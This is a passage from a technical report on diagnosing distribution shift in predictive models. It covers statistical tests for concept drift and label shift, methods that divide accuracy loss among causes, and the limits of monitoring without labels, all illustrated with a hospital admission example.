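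A poor estimate of the score V makes the test less likely to detect drift, but only a poor estimate of the other ratio, the density ratio of the inputs, causes extra false alarms. When Hu and Lei estimated this second ratio with random forests, the false alarm rate was too high in all the models they simulated. Neural networks kept the rate near 5% with moderate sample sizes.

Checking whether the weighted reference cases have the same input mix as the post-shock cases is a more informative test of the density ratio than the classifier's error rate on held-out cases, which some researchers suggest using. If the windows hardly differ, even the best possible classifier will be wrong nearly half the time, so a high error rate doesn't necessarily mean the ratio is poor.

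In a later version of the test, Hu and Lei compare every reference test case with every post-shock one instead of using separate batches. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) corrects this version by removing the main effect of errors in the density ratio, so small errors affect the result much less.

### Tests that avoid the density ratio

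Yan and Zhang directly compare outcomes between the two windows among cases with nearby inputs, giving closer cases more weight. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they give each case a new outcome drawn from similar cases in both windows combined, recalculate the statistic, and repeat the process many times. This is a smooth version of shuffling labels within groups. The test works best with few inputs because, with four or more, the bias from treating nearby cases as identical does not become negligible even in large samples.

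Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, train a model on each window to generate outcomes for given inputs. They compare the real outcomes in one window with those the other window's model generates for the same inputs. The method depends on overlap between the two windows' inputs, because a model has little data to learn from where its window has few cases.

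The newest method, from November 2026, is by Zhu and Zhao, in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026). It borrows from flow matching, a technique for training generative models to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. For each case, they draw a random number Z₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the number with the outcome:

Z_t = (1 − t) Z₀ + t Y

One model uses t, Z_t and the inputs to predict Y − Z₀, the direction from noise to outcome. A second model predicts the window from the same information. The test multiplies the two models' prediction errors, as in the generalised covariance measure. Under the null, this product averages zero at every combination of t, Z_t and inputs. A kernel statistic measures departures from zero across all regions, so positive averages in one region cannot cancel negative averages in another. The method can also detect a change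 in the spread of outcomes when their average stays the same.

### Why no test is valid for every case

All these methods depend on assumptions, and Lee and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the inputs and outcome are continuous. In that setting, a test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible null will detect any given concept drift at most 5% of the time, however many cases it uses, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

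The proof builds on Shah and Peters's result for conditional independence tests. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that requires only the conditioning variable to be continuous, so it also applies to yes-or-no outcomes such as admission.

No two cases have exactly the same value of a continuous input, so any test has to compare cases that are only similar. If the hospital recorded age to the microsecond, the data from shock B would have a second, absurd explanation. Some exact ages of older patients might go with an admission rate of 60% and others with 30%, alternating too finely and irregularly for anyone to find the pattern. Nearly all older patients would happen to have had ages of the first kind before the shock and ages of the second kind after it.

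In this world P(Y|X) has not changed, so the change is covariate shift. Yet a sample from this world would look just like a sample from shock B. A test that is valid for every null must rarely reject here, so it will rarely reject in shock B either. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) calls such a case a "blind spot" and explains that every real dependence has one for any given test.

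A weaker requirement is that, for each null distribution, the false alarm rate approaches 5% as data accumulate, however slowly. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that every such test still detects some real dependences barely more than 5% of the time, no matter how large the sample. But Sutherland also constructs a test that detects every real dependence more than 5% of the time, and whose detection rate approaches 100% when the dependence exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

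#### Assumptions that make a test possible

The theorem does not apply if the inputs take a limited number of values that recur in the data, so the comparison within two age groups is unaffected. However, twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, so most patients may still have a combination that no other patient shares, and the practical difficulty is much the same.

With continuous inputs, the most natural assumption is that P(Y|X) changes gradually with X. People aged 81 and 82 should have similar chances of admission, which rules out the absurd explanation above. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) shows that sorting a continuous input into bins gives a workable test under such smoothness assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) takes a similar approach and shuffles labels within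 the bins. Narrow bins contain few cases, but if the bins are too wide, a change in the input mix within a bin can be mistaken for concept drift.

*Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead assumes the direction of the relationship, for example that the risk of admission never falls with age. Under that assumption, if the hospital admitted post-shock patients less often than slightly younger pre-shock patients, the relationship between age and admission must have changed. The analyst does not have to choose a bin width but has to be sure about the direction.

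The analyst may already know a relation that these tests normally estimate, such as each person's chance of being in either group of a randomised study. After a shock, the equivalent is the chance that a patient with given inputs comes from the window before or after it. Nobody knows that chance, so tests that depend on the density ratio have to assume that a model can estimate the ratio accurately.

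A report of a significant result should state the assumption behind it. A hospital can more easily defend the claim that risk changes gradually with age than the claim that a classifier has correctly estimated a density ratio across 80 inputs.

### How often the tests detect drift

Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations, repeating each setting 500 times. In the simplest setting, the outcome is a linear function of ten inputs plus noise with occasional extreme values, and concept drift adds 0.5 to the outcome. In one version, the averages of four inputs differ between the windows by one standard deviation, so the density ratio has no upper limit. In the other, they cut off every input at −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the ratio bounded. The table gives the percentage of repetitions in which each test detected the drift with n = 2,000.

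| Test | Bounded density ratio | Unbounded density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lei | 99.6% | 68.8% |
| Chen and Lei | 99.4% | 67.4% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 93.0% | 70.2% |
| RCIT | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Later version of Yan and Zhang's test | 98.8% | 52.0% |
| Weighted MMD | 100% | 9.4% |
| Weighted domain classifier | 99.0% | 8.8% |

False alarm rates for these tests were between 2.4% and 7.0%, so with an unbounded ratio the last two tests hardly did better than chance. Detection was worse in smaller samples. With n = 200 and an unbounded ratio, Hu and Lei's test detected the drift only 7.4% of the time. Truncating the inputs also makes the two windows more alike, so the gap between the columns reflects both the smaller covariate shift and the bound.

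No test was best in every setting. In a second scenario, the drift mainly reduced the spread of the outcome. The generalised covariance measure detected this drift only 4.2% of the time with an unbounded ratio and n = 2,000, while RCIT detected it 98.2%.

Zhu and Zhao found a similar weakness in Hu and Lei's test when they used linear logistic regression to estimate its ratios. They ran both tests with five inputs and 2,000 cases per window. When drift doubled the outcome's standard deviation, their own test detected it every time and Hu and Lei's test detected it 6.4% of the time. The choice of classifier probably explains this, because a change in spread makes the log of the density ratio a curve, which a linear model cannot represent. Their test's advantage also matters only for outcomes such as length of stay, because the rate of a yes-or-no outcome determines its spread.

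With 100 inputs that each moved by 0.4 standard deviations, the same version of Hu and Lei's test rejected a true null 47.4% of the time. The number of inputs was not the only cause, because the test's false alarm rate was 2.6% in another simulation where only four of 100 inputs moved. Small shifts in all 100 inputs together separate the windows much more. The false alarm rate of Zhu and Zhao's test stayed at 6.4%, but the test was not always the most sensitive. With 100 inputs and three outcomes, it detected a doubling of the standard deviation 56.6% of the time, compared with 100% for a version of Gao and colleagues' test.

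Lee and colleagues also created artificial shifts in two real data sets, one on diamond prices with six inputs and one on superconductors with 81. On the diamond data, most tests kept the false alarm rate near 5%. On the superconductor data, several density-ratio tests gave too many false alarms when a linear model estimated the ratio. A more flexible model reduced the problem. Among the converted independence tests, the generalised covariance measure with random forests had the highest power on both data sets, although its false alarm rate on the superconductor data rose with sample size. It took 24 seconds on 2,000 superconductors, compared with more than five minutes for the later version of Yan and Zhang's test.

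These results support running two tests with different weaknesses and checking both, like the regression, on pre-shock samples with different input mixes. A test that often rejects on these samples is not safe to use for the real comparison.

### Telling label shift from other concept drift

If P(Y|X) has changed, the analyst next checks whether the change is label shift, which the hospital can fix with one correction to the odds. Label shift leaves P(X|Y) the same, so the analyst compares the inputs of admitted patients before and after the shock, then does the same for patients sent home. Because the outcome has only two values, the hardness theorem does not apply, and the tests from the previous section work without a density ratio.

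| Older patients as a share of | Before | Shock A | Shock B | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those admitted | 56% | 20% | 39% | 56% |
| Those sent home | 18% | 4% | 27% | 18% |

With 1,000 arrivals in each window, shock B gives z values of about −4.0 for admitted patients and 4.4 for those sent home, so the hospital can reject label shift. The same test also rejects label shift for shock A, so the analyst needs the results for both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y).

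| P(Y\|X) | P(X\|Y) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changed | Covariate shift |
| Changed | Same | Label shift |
| Changed | Changed | Another form of concept drift |
| Same | Same | Usually no change |

Polo, Izbicki and Lacerda (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, provide DetectShift, software that tests both of these distributions, along with P(X), P(Y) and P(X,Y). It uses the same kind of statistic for each, so the analyst can compare the sizes of the changes as well as their p-values.

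Small samples can lead an analyst to the wrong row of the table. With 100 arrivals per window, shock B gives a z of about −2.3 for the admission rate of older patients, so the hospital would conclude that P(Y|X) has changed. The two comparisons within outcome classes give z values of only −1.3 and 1.4. An analyst who read these as "no change" would diagnose label shift and lower the odds for every patient, including the younger ones, whose predictions were correct. This mistake is more likely when the outcome is rare, because one of the classes will contain very few cases.

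The opposite error is to reject label shift when the single correction would still work. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) describes a broader pattern, in which the distribution of inputs changes by the same factor h(x) in every outcome class. Suppose an outbreak raises the admission rate while the closure of a nearby hospital brings in patients from another district. If district is unrelated to age or admission, its distribution changes equally among those admitted and those sent home. The test rejects label shift, but one factor still corrects every patient's odds. The regression with a period term would show this as a period effect with no interactions.

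Label shift can also hold separately within groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes a model in which the outcome rate changes by a different amount for each value of certain inputs, while the remaining inputs keep the same distribution among cases that share those values and the same outcome. An outbreak confined to older people could fit this model if symptoms were distributed as before among the older patients admitted and among those sent home. The hospital would then need a separate correction for each age group. A stricter admission rule would normally not fit, because the older patients the hospital still admitted would be sicker than before.

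Finally, both windows must contain cases of every outcome. Lipton and colleagues require this of the old data because their correction only reweights existing cases. If a model sorts patients by diagnosis and the shock is a new disease, the old data has no patients with that diagnosis to compare or reweight, so the hospital has to collect new labels.

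## Measuring how much each change contributed to the loss of accuracy

After a shock, an analyst may find that both the inputs and the outcomes for given inputs have changed. The tests that detect these changes do not measure how much each one reduced accuracy. The two changes can also move the error rate in opposite directions, so the total change in error can be small even when each effect is large.

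Suppose shocks A and B hit the hospital together. Older patients now make up 7.5% of arrivals instead of 30%, and the hospital admits 30% of them instead of 60%. The model still predicts admission for every older patient, so it is wrong about 70% of them instead of 40%, and it is still wrong about 20% of younger patients. The overall error rate is 0.925 × 0.2 + 0.075 × 0.7 = 23.75%, down from 26%. A manager who watched only this rate would think the model had improved, even though it is now wrong about most older patients.

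The new age mix no longer counts as covariate shift, but it still affects the error rate, and the hospital needs to separate that effect from the effect of concept drift.

### One change at a time

The natural approach is to calculate what the error rate would have been if only one of the two changes had happened.

| Error rate | Old admission rates | New admission rates |
|---|---|---|
| Old age mix | 26% | 35% |
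| New age mix | 21.5% | 23.75% |

The hospital observes only the 26% and 23.75% rates, but it can estimate the other two by reweighting. It gets 21.5% by weighting pre-shock patients by the density ratio, which is 0.25 for older patients and 1.32 for younger ones. It gets 35% by weighting post-shock patients by the inverse of that ratio, which is 4 for older patients and 0.76 for younger ones.

If the age mix changes first, the error rate goes from 26% to 21.5% and then to 23.75%, so the new mix contributes −4.5 percentage points and concept drift contributes +2.25. If the admission rates change first, the error rate goes from 26% to 35% and then to 23.75%, so concept drift contributes +9 points and the new mix contributes −11.25. Both pairs add up to −2.25, but concept drift's contribution is four times as large when the admission rates change first.

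The gap comes from an interaction between the two changes. Concept drift raises the error rate only for older patients, by 30 points, so its effect on the overall error rate depends on the share of patients who are older. Multiplying the 30-point rise by the 22.5-point fall in that share gives 6.75 points, which neither change would have produced alone. In either order, these points count toward whichever change comes second.

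Economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to break down pay gaps between groups. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out the connection in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, and they change the inputs before the outcomes. Credit-risk analysts may also use a fixed order. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit models that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The analyst checks whether a change in the portfolio's composition explains the loss, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes any remaining gap to model degradation, interpreted as concept drift. That remainder would also contain the interaction and any mistakes in the earlier steps. A procedure that starts only after performance falls would not start in the hospital,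 where the error rate improved.

The Shapley value averages each change's contribution over all possible orders, so there is no need to choose one. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are the two changes, and their Shapley values are −7.875 points for the new mix and +5.625 points for concept drift.

### Comparing the inputs that both windows share

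Reweighting one window to match the other can go badly wrong when some kind of case has nearly vanished. If only three older patients came after the shock, the estimate of 35% would depend on three people with enormous weights. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore measure concept drift on a third mix of inputs, chosen to resemble both windows. Let p(x) be how common inputs x were before the shock and q(x) how common they are afterwards. The shared distribution is

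s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the analyst scales the results to add up to 1. A kind of case gets a large share only if it is common in both windows. For older patients the formula gives 0.3 × 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.06, and for younger ones 0.7 × 0.925 / 1.625 = 0.398. After scaling, older patients make up 13.1% of the shared distribution.

Now let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates for inputs x before and after the shock, and let E with a subscript mean the average over that distribution of inputs. The total change in error is the sum of three terms:

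- E_s[R_P] − E_p[R_P], the move from the old inputs to the shared ones, at the old error rates
- E_s[R_Q − R_P], the effect of concept drift on the shared inputs
- E_q[R_Q] − E_s[R_Q], the move from the shared inputs to the new ones, at the new error rates

In the hospital, the average error goes from 26% to 22.6%, then to 26.5%, then to 23.75%, so the three terms are about −3.4, +3.9 and −2.8 percentage points.

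A domain classifier provides the weights for this calculation:

1. Use only cases that the model did not learn from. Otherwise overfitting, which makes a model look too good on its own training data, will pass for damage from the shock.
2. Train a domain classifier on the inputs to get c(x), the estimated probability that a case comes from the post-shock window.
3. If the windows are the same size, weight each pre-shock case by c(x) and each post-shock case by 1 − c(x). Unequal windows need an adjustment for their sizes.
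4. Calculate the ordinary and the weighted error rate in each window, and subtract each of the four rates from the next.
5. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to see how much the terms vary by chance.

c is 0.2 for an older patient and 0.57 for a younger one. With these weights, older patients make up 13.1% of both windows. A case that the classifier can confidently place in its own window gets a weight near zero, because the other window contains few cases like it.

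The sizes of the terms can also help in choosing a repair. If the first term is large, cases that the model always predicted poorly have become more common. The old data contain examples of them, so Cai and colleagues suggest refitting the model with more weight on those examples. If the second is large, the organisation needs new labels or an additional input that makes the relation stable again. If the third is large, the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the training data, so the organisation should collect labels for those cases.

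### Why the methods disagree

All the methods show that the error rate rose by 30 points for older patients and did not change for younger ones. They differ only in how many older patients they count.

| Method | Effect of the new age mix | Effect of concept drift | Older share used for concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age mix first | −4.5 | +2.25 | 7.5% |
| Admission rates first | −11.25 | +9 | 30% |
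| Shapley average | −7.875 | +5.625 | 18.75% |
| Cai and colleagues | −3.4 and −2.8 | +3.9 | 13.1% |

Drift adds 2.25 percentage points to the error rate among the patients who come to the hospital now. It would add 9 points among the old mix of patients, which matters if older people return while the new admission rule stays in force. The hospital's error rate would then be 35%, which it could not have predicted from the current rate of 23.75% alone. The shared distribution gives the effect of drift among the kinds of patients for whom both windows provide evidence. The Shapley average corresponds to a mix halfway between the old and the new, which may never occur, but it is a reasonable choice when someone needs a single number for each change and has no reason to prefer either order.

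The loss attributed to concept drift also depends on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues mention two alternatives. The first makes s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Older patients then make up 9.7% of it, and concept drift accounts for 2.9 points of the loss. The second adds p(x) and q(x), but drops any input that is much rarer in one window than in the other. If the cut-off keeps older patients, who are a quarter as common as before, concept drift accounts for 5.6 points, the same as the Shapley average. If a stricter cut-off drops them, concept drift accounts for none of the loss. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on this choice, but one kind of change clearly dominated in their experiments.

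Concept drift can also affect the terms for the inputs. The last term for the hospital is −2.8 points because it uses the new error rate for older patients. At their old error rate, the same fall in their share of patients, from 13.1% to 7.5%, would have given only −1.1 points. For a model with a few groups of cases, the clearest report is therefore the table of four error rates together with the error rate in each group, because a reader can derive every other figure from these.

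### Matching remedies to diagnoses in census data

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use 2018 US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They set up each problem so that they knew what had changed. In one, they trained a model on data from West Virginia that left out education, then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Education affects employment, so leaving it out creates concept drift. In another, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to people of all ages. In a third, the training data covered all ages but included too many people aged 25 or under.

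| | West Virginia to Maryland | Only the young to all ages | Too many young to all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to shared inputs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Concept drift | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Move to new inputs | 1.4 | 17.2 | 5.2 |
| Remedy | add education | collect data on all ages | reweight the old data |
| Accuracy on the new population | 61% to 70% | 66% to 73% | 69% to 80% |

The first three rows give the rise in error in percentage points, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1 point. The diagnosis was correct each time, and each remedy worked. Adding education also took less new data than it might appear, because it required only the extra column for people already in the West Virginia data and for those the model would make predictions for in Maryland, without the new labels needed to retrain the model from scratch.

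The choice of remedy follows less clearly from the diagnosis in the last column. The largest term is the move to new inputs, which would normally call for more data. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the move to shared inputs had become larger than in the extreme case. Reweighting was possible because the old data contained some older people, which an analyst can check directly. Cai and colleagues also accept that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. They report one remedy for each problem, so their results do not show that another would have done worse.

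The size of a term also does not predict how much accuracy a repair will restore. Reweighting raised accuracy by 11 points, although the three terms in that column add up to a loss of only 7.5. New data recovered 7 of the 17.4 points lost in the middle column, perhaps because it is harder to predict whether older adults work. Cai and colleagues expected predictions to be easier for young people, since most of them are still in school.

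The hospital example shows why the accuracy gained by refitting a model can differ from the accuracy lost to concept drift. With the new age mix and admission rates, the best rule is to predict that nobody needs a bed, which is wrong 20.75% of the time. Refitting the model would therefore lower the error rate by 3 percentage points, more than the 2.25 points that concept drift added among current patients. If the older patients came back, refitting would lower the error rate by 12 points, from 35% to 23%. To find out how much a repair improves accuracy, the hospital has to test the repaired model on labelled post-shock cases that it did not use for the repair.

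A decomposition can also explain why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues studied models that classify land use from satellite images, training them on images from before 2013 and testing them on images from 2016 onwards. They compared an ordinary neural network with one trained using DANN, a method that makes the network's internal descriptions of old and new images look the same. They used these descriptions as the inputs to the decomposition.

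| Loss of accuracy, in points | Ordinary network | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Move to shared inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Concept drift | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Move to new inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |

DANN removed most of the accuracy loss caused by changed inputs, as it was designed to do. But images that now had similar descriptions no longer had similar labels, so concept drift added almost as much loss as DANN had removed.

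In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) assembled 172 pairs of old and new populations from eight data sets. They found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most prevalent, although most research on distribution shift concerns changes in P(X). Methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. These results make covariate shift a poor default assumption, but they do not show how likely each kind of change is at any particular hospital, because benchmark data sets are not a random sample of system shocks.

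### Dividing the loss among causal mechanisms

"The inputs changed" is a vague diagnosis for a model with 30 inputs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss more finely, using a diagram of which variables cause which. In such a diagram, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(all variables) = product of P(variable | its direct causes)

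Each factor is a mechanism, such as how blood pressure depends on age. To measure one mechanism's contribution, the analyst switches the mechanisms from their old form to their new form one at a time and records how much the average loss changes when that mechanism switches. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders of switching. If the only mechanisms are P(X) and P(Y|X), the method gives the hospital values of −7.875 for P(X) and +5.625 for P(Y|X).

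Most combinations of switched and unswitched mechanisms never occurred, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the loss for each by reweighting pre-shock cases. The weight is a product of density ratios, one for each switched mechanism, which they estimate with domain classifiers. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations, so problems with many more mechanisms require approximations.

The method needs to know a lot in advance. The causal diagram must be right and every variable in it recorded, the mechanisms must change independently, and every kind of case that occurs after the shock must have occurred before it. Zhang and colleagues show why data on the loss alone cannot replace the diagram. Suppose a model predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number, and its loss is the squared error. In one world, X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In another, Y causes X and the average of Y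 moves by the same amount. In both worlds the effect is the average plus random noise, and the loss changes by

(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The loss of accuracy should be attributed to a change in X in one case and to a change in Y in the other. This report calls the first change covariate shift and the second label shift, and both have exactly the same effect on the model.

Their main case study is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on records from four hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older patients, and applied it to four hospitals in the South. They used only 250 southern patients to imitate a recent deployment. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. Using the method, they attributed 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5%, to the age distribution.

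The researchers then added more older Midwestern patients to the training data. This removed 36.6% of the rise and worked better than retraining on the southern patients, with or without the Midwestern ones. An organisation with few post-shock labels can therefore sometimes improve a model more by adding old data than by retraining on new data. However, the researchers had created the age difference themselves, so the case study tests whether the method finds a known change in the inputs, and nobody knows how the other 70% should be divided.

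### Dividing the loss among inputs and subgroups

Feng and colleagues' method does not need a full causal diagram. It first divides the loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes, then measures how well a change involving only certain inputs would explain how the loss varies across different kinds of cases. An input that explains all of this variation scores 1, much like an R² of 1 in regression. When several inputs explain the same variation, a Shapley average divides the credit among them.

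They applied this to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, and most of the loss came from differences in the inputs. Nearly every input had a significantly different average in the two groups, so testing the inputs one by one would not have narrowed down the causes. The decomposition pointed mainly to two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. It was unclear from the data which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

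An average loss can also hide a group that has lost much more accuracy than the rest, as older patients have in the example. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for such groups with a method called SHIFT. The user sets a minimum group size and a minimum loss. SHIFT then tests whether any group of at least that size has lost more than the minimum because of changes in the inputs, and runs a separate test for changes in the outcomes. In the hospital, all of the 30-point loss among older patients comes from the outcomes, because the model has no other input whose mix could have changed within the group, so the order of the changes no longer matters. But a user who set the minimum group size at 10% of patients would miss the problem, because older patients are now only 7.5%.

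When SHIFT finds an affected group, it looks for the inputs responsible. Singh and colleagues applied it to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The most important input for both kinds of change was the number of emergency visits. They suspected that its definition had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted the figure differently. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant loss due to the inputs. A decomposition can therefore reveal a recording fault that the first checks missed.

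They also tested whether a narrow diagnosis leads to a better repair. A model trained in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance was less accurate in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone, with all the inputs, raised its ROC AUC from 69.2 to 73.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Updating it only for the affected group and only for demographic inputs raised it to 74.8. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. The full retraining also appeared to harm one subgroup, scoring 41.8 there against 66.4 for the narrow update, but the subgroup was so small that each estimate had a margin of error of more than 15 points.

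Feng and colleagues had earlier analysed almost the same problem and reached a different answer. They attributed the loss mainly to the outcomes and named annual income as the most important input, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. The design of their method may partly explain the difference. It treats sex, age and race as a baseline and does not score them separately, so it could not have named them. When a method cannot name an input as a cause, the input's absence from the results is little evidence that it did not contribute.

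Some methods explain a change in the model's predictions rather than in its accuracy. *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of subgroups, such as the share of low earners among people with jobs. It would attribute the fall in the hospital's average prediction, from 32% to 23%, to the smaller share of older patients. It would not detect the new admission rule, because the rule does not change the model's predictions.

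### Finding the inputs behind concept drift

Once an analyst has established concept drift, the next step is to find out which inputs now have a different relation to the outcome. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the old model and look for the simplest correction that makes it fit the post-shock outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, the corrected model is

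log odds of the outcome = old model's log odds + δ₁X₁ + δ₂X₂ + …

A penalty on the size of the δ terms sets most of them to zero, and the inputs whose terms remain are the explanation. In the hospital, older age would have a correction of about −1.25, which the penalty would move slightly toward zero, and other inputs would have none.

A correction may also repair a flaw that the old model had before the shock. One version of the method, SGShift-A, therefore fits a correction common to both windows and attributes only the remainder to the shock. Another, SGShift-K, reduces false discoveries by adding "knockoffs", which are artificial copies of the inputs that keep the relationships among the real inputs but have no connection of their own to the outcome. It flags an input only if that input explains the change clearly better than its copy does.

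Lyu and colleagues tested this by altering the effects of randomly chosen inputs in three medical data sets. They scored each method by ROC AUC, here the probability that it ranks an altered input above an unaltered one. When they altered only a few inputs, SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99, and three simpler methods scored between 0.64 and 0.83. On hospital cost data, SGShift-K found more than half of the altered inputs from 100 post-shock cases and more than 85% from 500, while wrongly selecting 5% of the unaltered ones.

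They also applied the method to real records of COVID-19 patients from before and after the Omicron variant arrived. Respiratory failure was the most important input for every type of model. Its correction was negative, meaning that it had become a weaker sign that a patient would be hospitalised. This fits other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease than Delta, but it supports the method less strongly than the experiments with known answers do, because people can find a plausible medical explanation for many possible lists of inputs.

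Lyu and colleagues' evidence does not establish that the real changes were concept drift. Reweighting the old data to match the new inputs recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, and they concluded that covariate shift alone could not explain the loss. But covariate shift can cause a loss that reweighting cannot repair. When older patients come to make up 60% of the hospital's arrivals, for example, reweighting recovers none of the rise in the error rate, because the model already uses the best rule for each age group. Lyu and colleagues also suspect they had too few cases for reweighting to work well. Comparing error rates among similar cases, as Cai and colleagues do, would have been a more direct check.

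### Thin overlap, few labels and the choice of metric

No decomposition can divide the loss between covariate shift and concept drift for a kind of case that appears in only one window. If a new group of patients arrives after the shock and the model does badly on them, the method of Cai and colleagues attributes the loss to the shift to new inputs. These patients may always have been hard to predict, or their admission rate may have changed last month, and without earlier outcomes nobody can tell which. Including an input that changes with the date, such as a record number, creates the same problem artificially, because the estimate of concept drift then depends on the few cases that the domain classifier can't confidently place in one window.

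Measuring the loss of accuracy from drift also takes more labels than detecting drift. With 1,000 patients in each window, the error rate for older patients rises by 30 points with a standard error of 6, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But across all current patients, the estimated loss from drift is 2.25 points with a margin of error of 3.7, so the true effect could range from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 6. Most of this uncertainty comes from younger patients, who make up 92.5% of arrivals and whose error rate also varies by chance. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 14,000 patients in each window. If the hospital is confident that nothing changed for younger patients, it can leave them out of the calculation and reduce the margin to 0.9 points.

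Estimating density ratios adds uncertainty. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only after a correction for errors in the fitted models. SHIFT keeps an input as a possible explanation unless a test rules it out, so having few labels leaves more inputs on the list.

How much each change contributed depends on how accuracy is measured. The hospital's error rate fell by 2.25 points after the combined shock. But if managers add up the predicted probabilities to plan beds, they will expect 230 admissions per 1,000 arrivals, when only 207.5 patients will need a bed. This forecast was exact before the shock, so by this measure the model has become 2.25 points worse. If the calculation changes the age mix first, concept drift accounts for all of the forecast error. The hospital should choose the measure that matches how staff use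 the model before it calculates any shares.

The methods of Cai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues require a loss that the analyst can calculate for each case and then average. They therefore do not work for the F1 score, which is not such an average, or for ROC AUC, which compares pairs of cases. An analyst whose organisation reports either measure can decompose the error rate or the Brier score instead, but the shares attributed to each change may not apply to the reported measure.

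## Diagnosis when outcomes arrive late or never

An analyst needs outcomes for post-shock cases to test whether P(Y|X) has changed or to measure the harm from a change, and these outcomes can take a long time to arrive. As Solozobov notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a card company learns of a fraud only when the customer reports it, days or weeks later, and some clinical outcomes take years. The label delay is the time between a prediction and its outcome becoming known. Until it has passed, the organisation has only the inputs of its new cases and whatever it can calculate from them. Suppose the emergency department's admission records reach the analyst a month late.

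### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example of concept drift. A model sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and overnight everything called a cat becomes a dog and everything called a dog becomes a cat. The new P(Y|X) is one minus the old one, so a model that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time. Nobody can detect the change without new labels, because the new pictures look exactly like the old ones.

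The same argument applies to less extreme changes. Unlabelled cases are a sample from P(X), which is compatible with any P(Y|X), so an analyst can use them to detect a change in P(X) but not to confirm that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. In shock A, an input test would detect that fewer older patients come, but the result would be the same if the hospital had also changed its admission rule. An analyst who calls this covariate shift is relying on knowledge from outside the data.

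In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) acknowledge that without labels they can detect drift only when P(X) changes, either alone or together with P(Y|X). Their method cannot tell these two cases apart because it tests only for a change in P(X).

More elaborate calculations have the same limit. Once the models are fixed, a model's predictions, its confidence and its disagreement with a second model depend only on the inputs, so their distributions can't change unless the input distribution does. Drift in the predictions is visible without labels, but as Naveed and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the model performs worse.

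However, unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Before the shock, older patients made up 56% of those admitted and 18% of those sent home. Pure label shift would leave these figures unchanged, so the older share of all arrivals would have to lie between 18% and 56%, whatever the admission rate. In shock A the share is 7.5%, so the change cannot be pure label shift. It could still be covariate shift or another form of concept drift.

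### A monitor tested on each change separately

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests this limit on tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on millions of artificial data sets so that they can make predictions for a new table from some labelled rows without further training. The paper's monitor, CALD, needs no labels for the new cases. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a set of old labelled cases while giving different predictions than before on a batch of new ones. These goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old, which keeps the error on the old cases high. If the new cases are different, the model can meet both goals, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the old cases is unusually low.

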